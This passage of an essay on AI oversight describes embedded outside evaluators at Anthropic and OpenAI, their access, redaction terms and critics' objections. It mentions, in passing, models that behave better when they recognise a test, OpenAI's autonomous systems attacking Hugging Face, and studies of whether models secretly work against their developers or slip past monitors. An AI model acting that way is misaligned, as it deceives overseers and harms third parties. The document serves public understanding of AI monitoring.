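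Human staff will probably keep some power for a while, because the agents still fail at most of the code for serving models. A laboratory's leaders would also have to contend with rival companies and an army still made up of people. But the protection staff provide could weaken long before the last researcher leaves, because it depends on how many people understand the sensitive work.

### Outside assessors

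Outside evaluators could replace some of the witnesses that automation removes. Until recently, they mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. And much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, which evaluators can't learn by testing the model alone.

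This argument gained some force in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research says the problem arose too early in development for a test of the final model to catch it. After details of the attack came out, Amodei made his September pledge, and Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI as well. Anthropic and OpenAI also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

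Anthropic was the first to give this access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, it announced that it had started giving it to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish everything behind them, since some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Six METR staff now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in certain agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

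METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of further AI, an early form of the recursive self-improvement that Yudkowsky described. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

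These cuts may be less serious than they look, because evaluators who see more will usually have to leave out more. Weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed an internal Anthropic document for METR under terms that let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the three reviewers had seen only that document, which Anthropic wrote itself, so they had few secrets to reveal. When evaluators leave evidence out, the public has to trust their judgement rather than check it, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation.

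A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The table compares their terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Access | Subject | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of the company's risk teams | Anthropic's risks in general | Anthropic decides what falls into the agreed categories for removal. |
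| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model and monitoring records from one training run | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error, including any its own monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It may not publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it separately. |
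| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with at least one unreleased model | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | It may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside a model during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. |

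Some of the terms are reasonably strong. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo can publicly explain the limits on its work, and that OpenAI may not ask it to cut a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also appeal to that committee if it disagrees with OpenAI about access or cuts.

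They still fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any serious conversation. A worried engineer is unlikely to speak freely on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to others, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

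Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary action. But he thought that Goodfire's role looked more like contract work than inspection and that Altman had not kept his word.

None of these groups can stop a training run or the release of a model. They depend on the company for access, and the company can end the arrangement. Gyges raised this objection about METR before its team arrived at Anthropic, adding that METR had too few people and was too close to those it would judge. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banks' resident examiners, but those examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

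Embedded assessors also need vetting because they can see unreleased models. OpenAI checks Transluce's people for security risks and conflicts of interest and must approve each of them. The check is sensible after the thefts and leaks of recent years, but it gives the company some influence over who inspects it. A government agency could screen the assessors instead, and could also pay them and guarantee their access. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments might support embedded evaluators, EconoTimes reported.
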